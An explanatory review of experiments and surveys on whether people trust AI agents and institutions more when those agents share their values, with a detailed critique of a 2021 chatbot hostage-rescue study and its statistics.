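# How experiments test whether people trust AI agents that share their values in risk-taking tasks

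## What trust, shared values and risk mean in these experiments

AI agents are programs and robots that recommend actions to people or act on their behalf. How well people use these agents depends partly on trust. People who trust a system too little refuse to use it, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) call disuse in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*. People who trust it too much stop checking what it tells them, which is a form of misuse. Several research groups have tested whether people trust an agent more when its values resemble their own. Participants in these experiments face decisions in which a mistake leads to deaths, harm to health or lost money, though these consequences are often imaginary.

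*More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) describes an experiment built on a situation much like this. Suppose you are about to enter a building where a kidnapper is holding a hostage. An AI agent has scanned the building and reports traces of gunpowder. It advises you to put on armour, keep to protocol and hand the kidnapper over to the police. Another agent has the same sensors and gives the same report, but says that how you deal with the situation is up to you. You cannot check either scan, but you can tell from the advice what each agent values. The question is whether that changes how much risk you are willing to take on its advice.

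### Trust and vulnerability

Many definitions of trust in AI research come from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about people at work. The paper defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trusting party is willing because they expect the other to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control the other party. Being vulnerable here means having something important to lose.

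Without vulnerability, trust is hard to distinguish from predictability or cooperation. Staff can predict that a manager will punish anyone who brings bad news, so they keep it to themselves. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because she knows their boss would punish him for harming her, which leaves her little to lose. Mayer and colleagues also require an identifiable party whom the truster sees as acting of its own will, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. People often apply social norms and stereotypes to computers, usually without noticing, even though machines might seem not to meet this condition. Li and colleagues take this habit as a reason to expect trust in machines to resemble trust in people.

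Because of this definition, researchers use risk-taking tasks, in which following or refusing the agent can lead to a loss. If the building were an empty training site, you would lose nothing by following bad advice, so an observer who saw you follow it would learn very little about your trust. The same act is much more informative when there is a kidnapper inside. In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) advise experimenters to make sure participants have something at stake, since otherwise a study may measure only confidence. Of the 83 papers they reviewed, only 22 defined trust, and only three of the 11 different definitions in those papers mentioned vulnerability.

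Mayer and colleagues also distinguish being willing to take a risk from actually taking it, which is the only one of the two that can lead to a loss. In their model, a person compares their trust in the other party with the risk they perceive in the situation, and acts if the trust is greater. Perceived risk here covers the chances of gain and loss that have nothing to do with the other party. Two people who trust an agent equally may therefore act differently because one of them thinks the situation is more dangerous. An experimenter who wants to compare agents has to keep the danger the same for all of them, or at least measure how dangerous participants think it is.

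### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance is what a person does with an agent, such as following its advice or handing it a task, regardless of how the person feels about it. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust guides reliance, especially when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully. They define trust as an attitude towards the agent, and theirs is the most common definition in the papers that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed. Mayer and colleagues instead define trust as a willingness. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) connect the two definitions by treating the willingness as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. A definition that draws on both would describe trust as the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another's actions in the expectation that those actions will serve one's goals.

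Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. In an example from Vereschak and colleagues, one patient trusts the doctor who proposes a treatment but goes without it because they can't afford it. Another patient doubts the doctor but follows the advice because they have no other option. An experimenter who recorded only what the patients did would misjudge whether each one trusted the doctor.

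An agent is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not people trust it. Wisniewski and colleagues imagine a driver heading towards an accident that has blocked every lane. A state-of-the-art navigation system correctly recommends the next exit, but the driver, perhaps after a bad experience with the system, expects the detour to take longer and stays on the motorway. This driver fails to trust a trustworthy system. The opposite error, trusting an untrustworthy one, would be worse at the door of the building, where an agent that shares your outlook may have a faulty sensor. So even if people trust an agent more because it is similar to them, that trust may not be deserved.

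Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that make a party seem trustworthy: ability, which is skill in the task at hand; benevolence, which is a wish to do good to the person who trusts; and integrity, which is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. Shared values could plausibly affect trust through benevolence, since Mayer and colleagues expect an employee to see more goodwill in a supervisor with similar attitudes. They could also work through integrity, although a person can find principles acceptable without sharing them. Shared values have no obvious bearing on ability, since an agent that gives safety the same priority as you do may still read a scan badly.

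Mayer and colleagues say that people can cooperate without trust when the other party's motives clearly match their own, because little vulnerability remains. Taken strictly, this means you would need less trust in an agent if you knew for certain that it wanted exactly what you want. But you would still be exposed to its mistakes, and in practice nobody is certain of an agent's motives.

### Schwartz's ten values and the questionnaire

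Several of the experimenters use a list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as broad goals that guide people's lives across many situations. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, sorts them into ten types.

| Value | What it aims at |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
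| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Personal success through showing competence |
| Power | Control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break social rules |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself |
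| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |

People differ mainly in how they rank these goals. Schwartz explains in *Basic Human Values* that the ranking matters because the goals can conflict. Someone pursuing personal success will sometimes neglect people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Seeking novelty undermines old customs, so stimulation conflicts with tradition. Other values, such as conformity and tradition, are compatible. Schwartz arranges all ten values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Nearly everyone cares about both safety and freedom, so an agent shares your values only if it also puts the same one first when the two conflict.

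Researchers can use Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire to learn how a person ranks their values. *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, 2013) includes the full 40-item version. Each item describes a person in two sentences, and respondents mark how much that person is like them on a six-point scale, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". For example, one security item describes a man who wants safe surroundings and avoids anything that could endanger him, and one stimulation item describes a man who enjoys risk and is always looking for adventure. Respondents never have to name a value or think about their values in the abstract. The researcher scores their answers to produce a value profile, which ranks or scores how much the person cares about each of the ten values.

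Such a profile measures a person's values only roughly. On the 40-item version, the reliability of the ten scores averages 0.64, where 1 would mean that the items for a value agree perfectly. Saris and colleagues attribute this partly to some values covering items with quite different meanings. The questionnaire scores a wish to be rich as power, for instance, though it could equally express achievement. An agent built to match such a profile can therefore match the person's values only roughly.

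The items also leave out any context. Schwartz intends this because the theory treats values as goals that hold across situations, but he grants that people's priorities in a particular setting may vary around their general ones. Someone who loves adventure may want only caution from an adviser at the door of that building, so an agent written to match their general values may not match their priorities in the task.

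### Three meanings of "value similarity"

Researchers use the phrase "value similarity" for at least three different matches, and a finding about one need not carry over to the others.

Some experiments, including work by Mehrotra and colleagues, match agents to participants' questionnaire profiles. Each participant fills in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and the researcher writes agents whose remarks express values that are higher or lower in that participant's ranking. The match concerns what a person cares about in life generally, and participants can perceive it only through the wording of the agent's advice. A remark about following the law may come across as concern for security to one reader and as conformity to another.

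Other experiments match decisions or goals, so the agent chooses what the participant would choose or pursues the outcome the participant wants. Participants easily notice this kind of match, but they and the agent may have different reasons for the same choice. A person who values security may wait outside for the police to stay safe, while an agent that values conformity may wait because the regulations require it. Conversely, two parties with identical values will choose differently if they disagree about whether the kidnapper has a gun.

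In work with robots, similarity can mean that a person and a robot have matching reward weights, the numbers that set how much each of several competing goals counts in a decision. In an invented example, a person's weights on health and time add up to 1. Putting on armour takes 10 minutes, and a person who goes in without it loses 5 points of health on average. The penalty is then 10 times the weight on time with armour, and 5 times the weight on health without it. Armour is the better choice whenever the weight on health is above two thirds.

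- A person with a health weight of 0.8 compares a cost of 2 for the armour with a cost of 4 for going without, and puts it on.
- A robot with a health weight of 0.7 compares 3 with 3.5 and recommends the armour too.
- A robot with a health weight of 0.6 compares 4 with 3 and recommends going straight in.

The two robots differ by only 0.1 and give opposite advice, while a robot at 0.99 would agree with the person at 0.8. Even in a model this small, then, how close two agents' weights are does not determine whether they make the same decision. An experimenter can set the weights exactly and compute what the robot should recommend. But the weights cover only the goals somebody wrote into the model, and a person at the door may care about something else, such as the hostage's dignity or the kidnapper's life.

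### Assigned and perceived similarity

For any of these matches, the similarity an experimenter assigns can differ from the similarity participants perceive. Assigned similarity is the match the experimenter sets, usually at random. Perceived similarity is how similar participants say the agent's values are to their own. Mehrotra and colleagues assigned the similarity and then asked participants how similar they perceived the agent's values to be.

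Randomly assigning participants to agents supports a causal conclusion. If participants with a matched agent trust it more than participants with a mismatched one, the cause is either the match or something that came with it, such as more sensible advice. Perceived similarity is weaker evidence of cause, because something else may affect both perceived similarity and trust. For example, a participant may report that she trusts an agent and that it shares her values because she likes its polite tone. Trusting an agent may also lead participants to believe that it shares their values.

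Assigning participants an agent that shares their values is unlikely to affect their trust much if they do not notice the match. Researchers therefore add a manipulation check, which tests whether participants noticed the difference the experimenter meant to create. If the check fails, a study can still show that perceived similarity and trust are correlated, but not that the agent's values caused the trust. Part of the correlation may come from asking the same person two related questions a few minutes apart.

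### Three grades of risk

The loss in a risk-taking task may be imagined, simulated or real, and the grade decides what a researcher can observe.

When the loss is imagined, participants read about the building and say what they would do. The researcher can put any stake into the story, including death, which no ethics committee would allow as a real risk. These experiments measure subjective trust, meaning trust as participants report it on a questionnaire, and the choices participants say they would make. Participants don't go through a door, and they may be poor judges of what they would do in front of one.

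In a simulation, participants' losses are virtual, such as lost points, a drop in a character's health or the team running out of time. Researchers can observe behaviour, such as whether participants follow the advice, how long they hesitate and whether they hand over the decision. The task can also run for many rounds, which matters because in Mayer and colleagues' model each outcome changes how trustworthy the other party seems at the next encounter. However, virtual losses matter only as much as participants care about them. How far virtual outcomes can replace real ones is an open research question, according to Vereschak and colleagues.

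When an experiment uses real money, participants can lose something that matters outside it. Researchers can observe how much participants stake on the agent, which is a measure of behavioural trust (trust shown by what a person stakes on an agent or hands over to it). As Li and colleagues note, games with money let researchers infer trust from actual decisions, which leaves less room for answers given to look good. But the sums tend to be small, and losing a few euros is a poor substitute for losing a hostage. A large stake may also reflect a taste for gambling, which researchers can separate from trust only by measuring it or by offering the same gamble without the agent.

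People act for many reasons besides trust, so their behaviour is no purer a measure of trust than what they say. Vereschak and colleagues therefore recommend calling behavioural measures "trust-related". Mayer and colleagues ask researchers to measure willingness to be vulnerable with a survey or something like it, and to observe behaviour to measure the risk a person actually takes.

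## Surveys of trust in the institutions that manage risks

The idea that people trust those who share their values comes from research on how the public responds to hazards such as nuclear waste. Most people who live near a waste site cannot check whether it is safe, so they have to decide how far to trust the agency that runs it. In *Social Trust* (1995), Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich argued that people usually decide by whether the agency seems to share their goals, values and way of thinking, rather than by weighing evidence about it. Those similarities are much easier to judge than the safety of a waste site.

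Researchers call this the salient value similarity model. Salient values are the ones that matter in a particular situation (Yokoi and Nakayachi, 2019, *Study on effect of shared investing strategy on trust in AI*). Someone deciding whether to trust a forestry agency with fires near her home may care about safety and the look of the forest, but it should make no difference to her whether the agency's director shares her religion. She could also trust the agency on fires and distrust it on logging. Schwartz's questionnaire cannot measure this variation because it deliberately leaves out context. In the model, people also come to distrust an agency when they think its salient values differ from their own (Cvetkovich and Winter, 2004, *Seeing Eye-to-Eye on Natural Resource Management*).

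In the model, people rely on trust because they can't judge the risk themselves. A survey of 90 students by Siegrist and Cvetkovich in 2000 seemed to support this. Across 25 hazards, trust in the authorities was associated with lower perceived risk only when the students felt they knew little about the hazard. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the survey with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, and their results contradicted the original. In an exploratory analysis, trust seemed to matter more when people had experience of a threat and felt they had too little control over it. People who know a lot about a hazard may therefore still depend on trust. However, the original survey measured trust in the authorities' competence, so the failed replication provides little evidence about whether shared values produce trust.

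### Measuring shared values with five questions

Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth turned the model into something they could test with a survey in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (2000). They defined social trust as willingness to rely on the people responsible for decisions about technology, health or safety, which is close to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust. To measure value similarity, they used five statements about the institution:

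- It shares my values.
- It shares my opinions.
- It thinks as I do.
- It acts as I would.
- It shares my goals.

Earle and Cvetkovich had used a similar six-item version, which Mehrotra and colleagues later adapted for chatbots. None of the items names a value. To add salience, the researcher ties the statements to an issue, for instance by opening with "With respect to forest fire management", and respondents decide for themselves which values are relevant. The questionnaire therefore measures only perceived similarity. A high score could come from someone who has studied the agency's policies or from someone with a vague good feeling about it.

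Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth analysed the answers with a structural equation model. In this method, the researcher specifies which things influence which others, including things a questionnaire measures indirectly, such as trust. A computer then estimates how strong each link would have to be to reproduce the correlations in the answers. Their model assumes that value similarity influences social trust, which in turn influences the risks and benefits people see in a technology. They found a strong link between similarity and trust. The link from trust to perceived risk is less consistent across the literature. In some surveys, including theirs, trust accounts for much of the variation in perceived risk, up to 70%, while in others it accounts for only 5% to 20%.

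### Forest fires in Colorado

A 2004 survey in Colorado shows in more detail what this kind of model can establish. The US Forest Service wanted public support for removing the vegetation that feeds wildfires, both by controlled burning and by thinning with machines or chainsaws. Both methods carry some risk for people nearby. Researchers from Colorado State University and the Forest Service mailed a questionnaire to 1,200 landowners in rural parts of six counties, and 532 returned it. About half of the respondents lived in a forest.

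Average answers to the five similarity items ranged from 4.48 to 4.86 on a seven-point scale, slightly above neutral. Answers were highly consistent across the items (reliability 0.96), so respondents hardly distinguished sharing the agency's values from sharing its opinions or goals. The researchers measured trust by asking whether the Forest Service knew how to manage fires and would provide good information, and by having respondents give it a school grade, which averaged a B.

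The model gave these standardised coefficients, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one:

| Connection | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Value similarity to trust | 0.78 |
| Trust to a favourable view of burning | 0.27 |
| Trust to a favourable view of thinning | 0.23 |

Similarity and trust were therefore closely correlated, but trust accounted for only about 7% of the variation in views of burning (0.27 squared) and 5% of the variation in views of thinning. The researchers suggest that homeowners may trust the agency and still think fire is beyond anyone's control. This is the difference between trust and perceived risk in Mayer and colleagues' model, so a large gain in trust may change people's decisions very little.

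The researchers also tested whether similarity affected people's views only through trust. They added two direct paths to the model, from similarity to views of burning and from similarity to views of thinning. These paths improved the model's fit by 2.75 on the chi-square scale, well below the 5.99 needed for statistical significance, so the researchers kept the simpler model.

This test is easy to over-interpret because the direction of the arrows is an assumption. In the simpler model, the correlation between similarity and views of burning must be 0.78 × 0.27, or about 0.21. If the first arrow is reversed, so that people who already trust the Forest Service come to feel that it shares their values, the model predicts the same correlations and fits the data equally well, so no amount of data of this kind could distinguish the two models.

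### Trust and confidence

Another difficulty with the Colorado trust questions is that someone who agrees that the Forest Service knows how to plan a burn is describing its competence, and may have no opinion about its values. A model that Siegrist, Earle and Heinz Gutscher published in 2003, the year before the Colorado survey, separates the two. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, describe it as having two routes to cooperation, social trust and confidence. Social trust rests on a judgement that the other party's values are like one's own, while confidence rests on how well the other party has performed in the past. Either can lead people to follow advice, and both would count as trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, since either can make a person willing to be vulnerable.

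The two routes are linked in the model because social trust affects how people interpret a performance record. They may judge a mistake less harshly when it comes from someone whose motives they trust. This link draws on earlier research on first impressions, which found that information about a person's morals tends to outweigh information about their performance.

If the model applies to machines, an agent that shares your values should win more cooperation than an equally accurate one that doesn't, and an accurate agent should win more than an inaccurate one with the same values. Confidence depends on a track record, so apparent values should matter most when an agent is new. At the first building, you know only what the advice of the agent with the scanner reveals about its priorities, but by the tenth you also know how often it has been right. The model also implies a risk that people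 will excuse errors by an agent whose outlook they like.

Surveys support the model's general structure, but not every link in it. When Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher surveyed people about electromagnetic fields in 2003, past performance was only weakly connected with confidence, while social trust affected confidence directly. They suggested that respondents knew too little about the hazard to assess anyone's record, and relied instead on trust in the institution's motives. Earle and Siegrist checked this in 2006 by comparing a familiar risk with an unfamiliar one. Past performance did matter more for the familiar risk, but the link between confidence and cooperation was unexpectedly weak for the unfamiliar one. Pauer and colleagues also note that people's ratings of an authority's morals and of its competence are strongly correlated, so survey questions about the two may measure much the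 same thing.

### The prior-attitude objection

Suppose a shopper dislikes genetically modified (GM) food, and a regulator has approved it. In a survey, she says that the regulator doesn't share her values and that she doesn't trust it. Her view of the regulator's values may have caused her distrust, as in the salient value similarity model, or both answers may express what she already thought about GM food. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2006), in *Prior attitudes, salient value similarity, and dimensionality*, brought such prior attitudes into the study of trust in regulators alongside value similarity.

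People's prior attitude to a technology could by itself produce quite a large correlation between their ratings of value similarity and trust. If attitude correlated at 0.8 with each rating, and nothing else connected the two ratings, they would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Earle and Cvetkovich found correlations of 0.66 and 0.68 between value similarity and trust in two surveys about an agency that manages nuclear waste. Correlations of that size could arise even if shared values had no effect on trust.

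Some evidence suggests that attitudes come before trust. In *Trust in risk regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) used three British survey datasets to ask whether trust in regulators is a cause or a consequence of accepting GM food. Their results suggested that trust is more an expression of people's acceptance of GM food than a cause of it.

The objection is less persuasive for the Colorado survey, at least in this form. Homeowners' views of burning correlated only 0.27 with trust and about 0.21 with similarity. As a common cause, they would contribute about 0.06 (0.27 × 0.21) to the 0.78 correlation between similarity and trust, which is too little to explain it. Homeowners' general opinion of the Forest Service could explain it, however. Someone who had a good experience with a ranger years ago may rate the agency highly on every question. The objection requires only that people have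 some prior attitude, which may be toward either the institution or the technology.

A researcher can measure the prior attitude and remove its influence statistically, but this adjustment can remove too little or too much. If the survey measures the attitude poorly, some of its influence remains and looks like an effect of shared values. If the attitude is partly a result of trust, removing its influence also removes some of the effect the researcher is looking for.

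### From surveys to experiments

Defenders of the model can point to longitudinal studies. Pauer and colleagues cite work by Vivianne Visschers and Siegrist in which trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the Fukushima nuclear accident predicted how the public responded to the risk afterwards. *Residents' values and fuels management approaches* (Liou, Vogt and colleagues, 2008) followed residents' views of wildfire prevention for four years and found that those who saw the managers' values as similar to their own were more supportive throughout. These findings rule out the possibility that people adjusted their trust or similarity ratings to fit opinions they formed later. However, an attitude that people held from before the first questionnaire until the last could still explain the results, and people often hold the same view of nuclear power or of a government agency for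 decades.

Siegrist has since accepted much of this criticism. In *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), he reviews the research and concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group asked. He notes that most of the studies are surveys, which reveal little about cause, and calls for more experiments on whether trust shapes people's attitudes to a technology or results from them.

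In an experiment, the researcher decides whose values match the participant's, so the match doesn't depend on the participant's prior attitude. Meijnders, Midden and colleagues took this approach in *The role of similarity cues in the development of trust*, with 261 participants and a journalist writing about GM food. Twyman and colleagues used it with human advisers to test both routes of the trust and confidence model at once. Later experimenters replaced the humans with cars and medical programs that decide as the participant would.

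Twyman and colleagues asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, mining and taking heroin. An adviser from a government agency and another from a consumer organisation each gave a figure. One adviser's figures typically missed the true value by about 5% and the other's by about 20%. The students saw the true figure after each of the first 16 estimates, so they could learn which adviser was better, and then made 16 more without feedback. They also saw each adviser's answers to five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". One adviser's answers all matched the student's, and the other's were all the opposite.

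The students noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale of value similarity, they rated the matching adviser 5.54 and the other 3.29. They trusted an adviser more when the adviser was more accurate and when the adviser shared their values. Both effects appeared in their ratings of trust and in how close their estimates came to each adviser's figure, a measure of behavioural trust. The two effects were independent, which is consistent with the model's two routes. Twyman and colleagues found no sign that students were more lenient about the errors of an adviser who shared their values.

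This is much better evidence of cause than a survey provides, but the shared values don't clearly count as "salient", because a person's opinion about money, or about whether being sociable is good, has no obvious bearing on how dangerous scuba diving is. Students also trusted advisers of their own sex and age group more. They may have trusted people who seemed generally like them, in which case an agent could gain trust by sharing values that are irrelevant to its task.

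The experiment also roughly indicates how much the surveys may overstate the connection. Students' ratings of an adviser's similarity correlated with their stated trust at 0.25 when the government agency was more accurate and 0.30 when the consumer organisation was. These correlations are less than half the 0.66 and 0.68 found in the nuclear waste surveys. Twyman and colleagues think the wider range of hazards may explain the difference. Prior attitudes may also explain it, since people probably have stronger feelings about a nuclear waste agency than about an unfamiliar adviser who provides accident statistics.

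## An experiment with five chatbot advisers in a hostage rescue

Twyman and colleagues found that students trusted a human adviser more when the adviser shared their opinions, even on matters unrelated to the advice. In 2021, Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether people also trust an AI agent more when its values resemble theirs. They put participants in a fictional hostage rescue with five chatbot advisers, and used each participant's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire to choose the values each adviser expressed. Participants rated how similar each agent was to them and how much they trusted it. Higher similarity ratings tended to go with higher trust ratings, but the similarity ratings did not follow the order the researchers had intended. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence that similar values cause trust than it was designed to be.

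The researchers recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and excluded 12 who failed an attention check. The remaining 89 were aged 22 to 32. Thirty-four had a European background and 29 came from the Asia-Pacific region, with smaller groups from elsewhere. The groups were too small to compare cultures.

### From a questionnaire to five agents

The researchers scored each value in a participant's questionnaire from 1 to 6, with lower scores for more important values. They sorted the ten values by score and split the list into five pairs. Agent G1 expressed the participant's two most important values, G2 the next two, and so on to G5, which expressed the two least important. Participants knew them as agents A to E.

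Sometimes two or more values had the same score, which could leave it unclear which agent should express them. The program then showed the participant two of the tied values at a time and asked which one they preferred. The exact rule is in an appendix to a doctoral thesis by Mehrotra (2024), *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*: each time a value won, the program took 0.05 off its score. The paper illustrates the procedure with this profile:

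| Value | Questionnaire score | Score after tie-breaks | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1 | 1.00 | G1 |
| Self-direction | 1 | 1.00 | G1 |
| Tradition | 2 | 1.90 | G2 |
| Conformity | 2 | 1.95 | G2 |
| Universalism | 2 | 2.00 | G3 |
| Power | 3 | 3.00 | G3 |
| Benevolence | 4 | 4.00 | G4 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 4.00 | G4 |
| Achievement | 5 | 5.00 | G5 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 6.00 | G5 |

Tradition, conformity and universalism all scored 2, but G2 had room for only two of them. Tradition beat both of the others, which lowered its score to 1.90. Conformity beat only universalism, which lowered its score to 1.95. Universalism beat neither, so it went to G3. The tie between security and self-direction made no difference because both belonged to G1.

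A ranking like this ignores how much more one value matters than another. According to the questionnaire, universalism and conformity matter equally to this person, yet universalism is assigned to a supposedly less similar agent. G3 also combines universalism with power, two values that conflict in Schwartz's theory. Ignoring these differences is a bigger problem for someone who cares about nearly everything. If all ten of her scores fall between 1 and 2, her "least similar" agent expresses two values that she described as a lot like her.

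### The advice

All five agents had the same sensors, reported the same traces of gunpowder, and recommended armour, so none could seem better informed than another. The researchers then added sentences to express each agent's two values. Two computer scientists and a cognitive scientist wrote these together and revised them three times.

For the profile in the table, G1 told the participant to "follow social orders & protocols" and to hand the kidnapper over to the police, in keeping with national security laws. It then let the participant decide what equipment to take and how to deal with the situation. The first part of the message expresses security, which conflicts with the self-direction expressed at the end. The ending also partly withdraws the recommendation to wear armour, so the agents gave different advice even though they reported the same facts. A participant might trust this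 agent less than another because its instructions are vague, whatever she thinks of its values.

Building the agents from each person's own profile reduces this problem. A sentence about freedom of choice is given to G1 for someone who ranks self-direction first, and to G5 for someone who ranks it last. If participants' profiles vary enough, the good and bad sentences are spread evenly over the five agents, and a difference in trust between G1 and G5 reflects the match in values more than the wording. But if most participants have similar profiles, which is quite possible among young people from universities, the same agents keep getting the same sentences, and the wording can still affect the difference in trust.

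The agents appeared in a random order for each participant, so none gained from always coming first. But G1 was always called Agent A and G5 was always called Agent E, and some people may read a ranking into the letters.

### The ratings and the stakes

After each message, participants answered three questions about similarity and five about trust, on a five-point scale from "totally agree" to "totally disagree". The similarity questions, which come from the surveys of trust in institutions, asked whether the agent acts as the participant would in this scenario, thinks like them and shares their values. Only the last question mentions values, and someone who would have worn armour anyway could agree that every agent acts as they would, because all five recommended armour.

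Three of the trust questions measured general trust, covering whether participants could depend on the agent, rely on it and trust its information. A fourth measured benevolence, or whether participants thought the agent would do its best to help. The researchers used the last question, on whether it was risky to interact with the agent, to measure willingness to be vulnerable. But that question measures perceived risk, which Mayer and colleagues treat as separate from willingness. The researchers did not measure trust in the agents' competence, since all five agents had the same information.

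Participants had very little at stake. They read and rated the advice, but they never entered a building or found out whether a scan had been right. Their only decision was which of the five agents they would take inside. For about half an hour's work, they could enter a raffle for five €20 prizes, and they could not lose anything through their choices. The experiment therefore measured subjective trust under imagined risk.

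In another respect, the setting should have made an effect of shared values easy to find, because the agents had no track record for participants to judge them by instead.

### Participants rated G2 above G1

The similarity rating was the manipulation check. If the design had worked, participants would have rated G1 as most similar to themselves and G5 as least similar. Instead, they rated both G2 and G3 as more similar than G1.

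This comparison gave a test statistic of 11.725 (p < 0.05), reported in the notation of Friedman's test, which checks whether people rank a set of things in a consistent order. If the test covered all 89 participants and all five agents, the statistic corresponds to an agreement of only about 0.03, on a scale from 0 (participants' rankings have nothing in common) to 1 (their rankings are identical). So the agents differed in how similar they seemed, but only slightly, and not in the intended order.

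The students in Twyman and colleagues' study had noticed the match easily, but they saw each adviser's responses to explicit statements of opinion. Participants in Mehrotra and colleagues' experiment had to infer an agent's values from a few sentences about how to conduct a raid.

Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the scenario made some values more relevant than others. Among participants who rated G2 above G1, the most common values in G1 were self-direction, universalism and achievement, and the most common in G2 were stimulation, benevolence and security. Security concerns safety, and stimulation might motivate someone to go in and save the hostage. The researchers think self-direction and universalism had less to do with a rescue, even though participants cared more about them in general. They conclude that agent designers should find out which values matter in the context, as well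 as how the user ranks values overall.

This fits the salient value similarity model, in which only the values that bear on the situation affect trust. *Are we on the same page*, a study of three institutions in the Dutch energy sector, also suggests that it matters which value two parties share. People saw an institution's values as more like their own, and trusted it more, when they and the institution both strongly endorsed biospheric values (concern for nature and the environment). A shared lack of concern for the environment increased trust less, even though the match was just as close.

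The explanation is plausible, but the count of values is poor evidence for it. Perhaps self-direction and universalism were the values that most of the 89 participants ranked highest. They would then be common in G1 even for people who rated G1 above G2, and the count would not explain why some people preferred G2. The researchers also proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and one could easily argue the opposite, since universalism is concern for the welfare of all people, which seems relevant when a hostage may die. A better test would be to put the same agents into a second scenario where different values matter and see whether the ratings change as predicted. Mehrotra and colleagues propose further work with several scenarios.

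The researchers' other main explanation is that participants read the sentences differently than intended. In the example profile, a reader who took the instruction to follow social orders as a sign of conformity would find one of G2's values in G1's message. The researchers did not ask participants which values they saw in each message. They could have checked the sentences beforehand by asking other people which value each one expressed.

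They add that people may be inconsistent about their own values. The questionnaire is also imprecise, so some of the values a participant ranked third or fourth probably belong in first or second place. This makes neighbouring agents the easiest to mix up, and swapping G1 with G2 damages the design less than swapping G1 with G5 would.

### The correlation between similarity and trust

After the manipulation check failed, the researchers set the five categories aside and analysed only the ratings. Each data point was one participant's similarity and trust scores for one agent. The paper reports 436 data points, nine fewer than 89 people rating five agents would produce.

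Kendall's rank correlation between similarity and general trust was 0.46. Leaving ties aside, this means that in about 73% of all pairs of sheets, the sheet with the higher similarity score also had the higher trust score. *Modelling Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, 2021), a short paper from the same month, gives the correlation as 0.54. It does not name the method, so the figure may be a different type of correlation calculated from the same data.

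The correlation with similarity was 0.47 for benevolence and 0.37 for willingness. In a linear regression, similarity ratings accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust ratings (r² = 0.308). The regression's predictions were typically off by 0.98 points on the five-point scale, compared with about 1.18 points for guessing the average trust score for every sheet. Knowing the similarity rating therefore reduces the error by roughly a sixth.

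Participants' choice of an agent to take inside pointed the same way. More than 72% chose the agent they had ranked highest on similarity and trust, whereas picking at random from five agents would give 20%. Fifty-five of the 89 explained their choice, and three researchers sorted the explanations into four themes:

| Reason for the choice | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| The agent had values in common with the participant | 42% |
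| The agent's advice was balanced | 23% |
| The advice led the participant to trust the agent | 16% |
| A belief about the agent unrelated to values or trust | 16% |

The 42% amounts to about 23 people, or roughly a quarter of all participants. One of them wrote that Agent A "thinks the same way as me". Participants had already answered three similarity questions about each of the five agents, including whether the agent "thinks like you", so they may have got this reason from the questionnaire. The themes also overlap. The researchers counted a participant who believed that Agent B "thinks 100% like me" under trust rather than common values. The balanced advice theme is a different explanation for the choice. One of these participants liked Agent B for combining risk-taking with following protocol, and someone could appreciate that in an adviser without sharing its values.

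### Two ratings from the same person

The same person gave the similarity and trust scores on each sheet within minutes of each other, so the scores can be correlated even if participants see no difference between the agents.

Two imaginary participants, Anna and Ben, each rate five agents. Anna likes technology and tends to agree with questionnaire statements, so she gives every agent a 4 for similarity and a 4 for trust. Ben is sceptical and gives every agent a 2 for both. Neither of them trusts any agent more than another or finds any agent more similar to them than another. But when a researcher pools their ten sheets, the five with high similarity are also the five with high trust, so the correlation is a perfect 1. The 436 sheets from a study with 89 participants, some like Anna and the rest like Ben, would show the same perfect correlation but contain no information about what makes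 people trust one agent more than another.

Real participants are less extreme, but the pooled analysis is still highly vulnerable to this problem. The 436 sheets form 94,830 pairs. Each participant rated at most five agents, which gives at most ten pairs per person, so at most 890 pairs contain two sheets from the same participant. The other 99% compare ratings from two different people, so differences in how generously people rate can affect the result.

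An r² of 0.308 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55. People's general tendencies to rate agents high or low could produce all of this pooled correlation if they accounted for 55% of the variation in each rating and shifted both ratings equally, while the other 45% varied from agent to agent with no link between similarity and trust. That is a large share to attribute to general tendencies, so they probably explain only part of the correlation, but they could explain a good deal of it.

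The willingness question gives a small hint that people's answering habits matter. Agreeing with it means that the agent seems risky, whereas agreeing with the other trust questions means more trust, so the researchers would have had to reverse its scores to get a positive correlation. Someone like Anna, who agrees with everything, would then score high on similarity and general trust but low on willingness. This would weaken the correlation for willingness, which is the lowest of the three at 0.37. The lower figure could also mean that the danger people see in an agent has less to do with its values.

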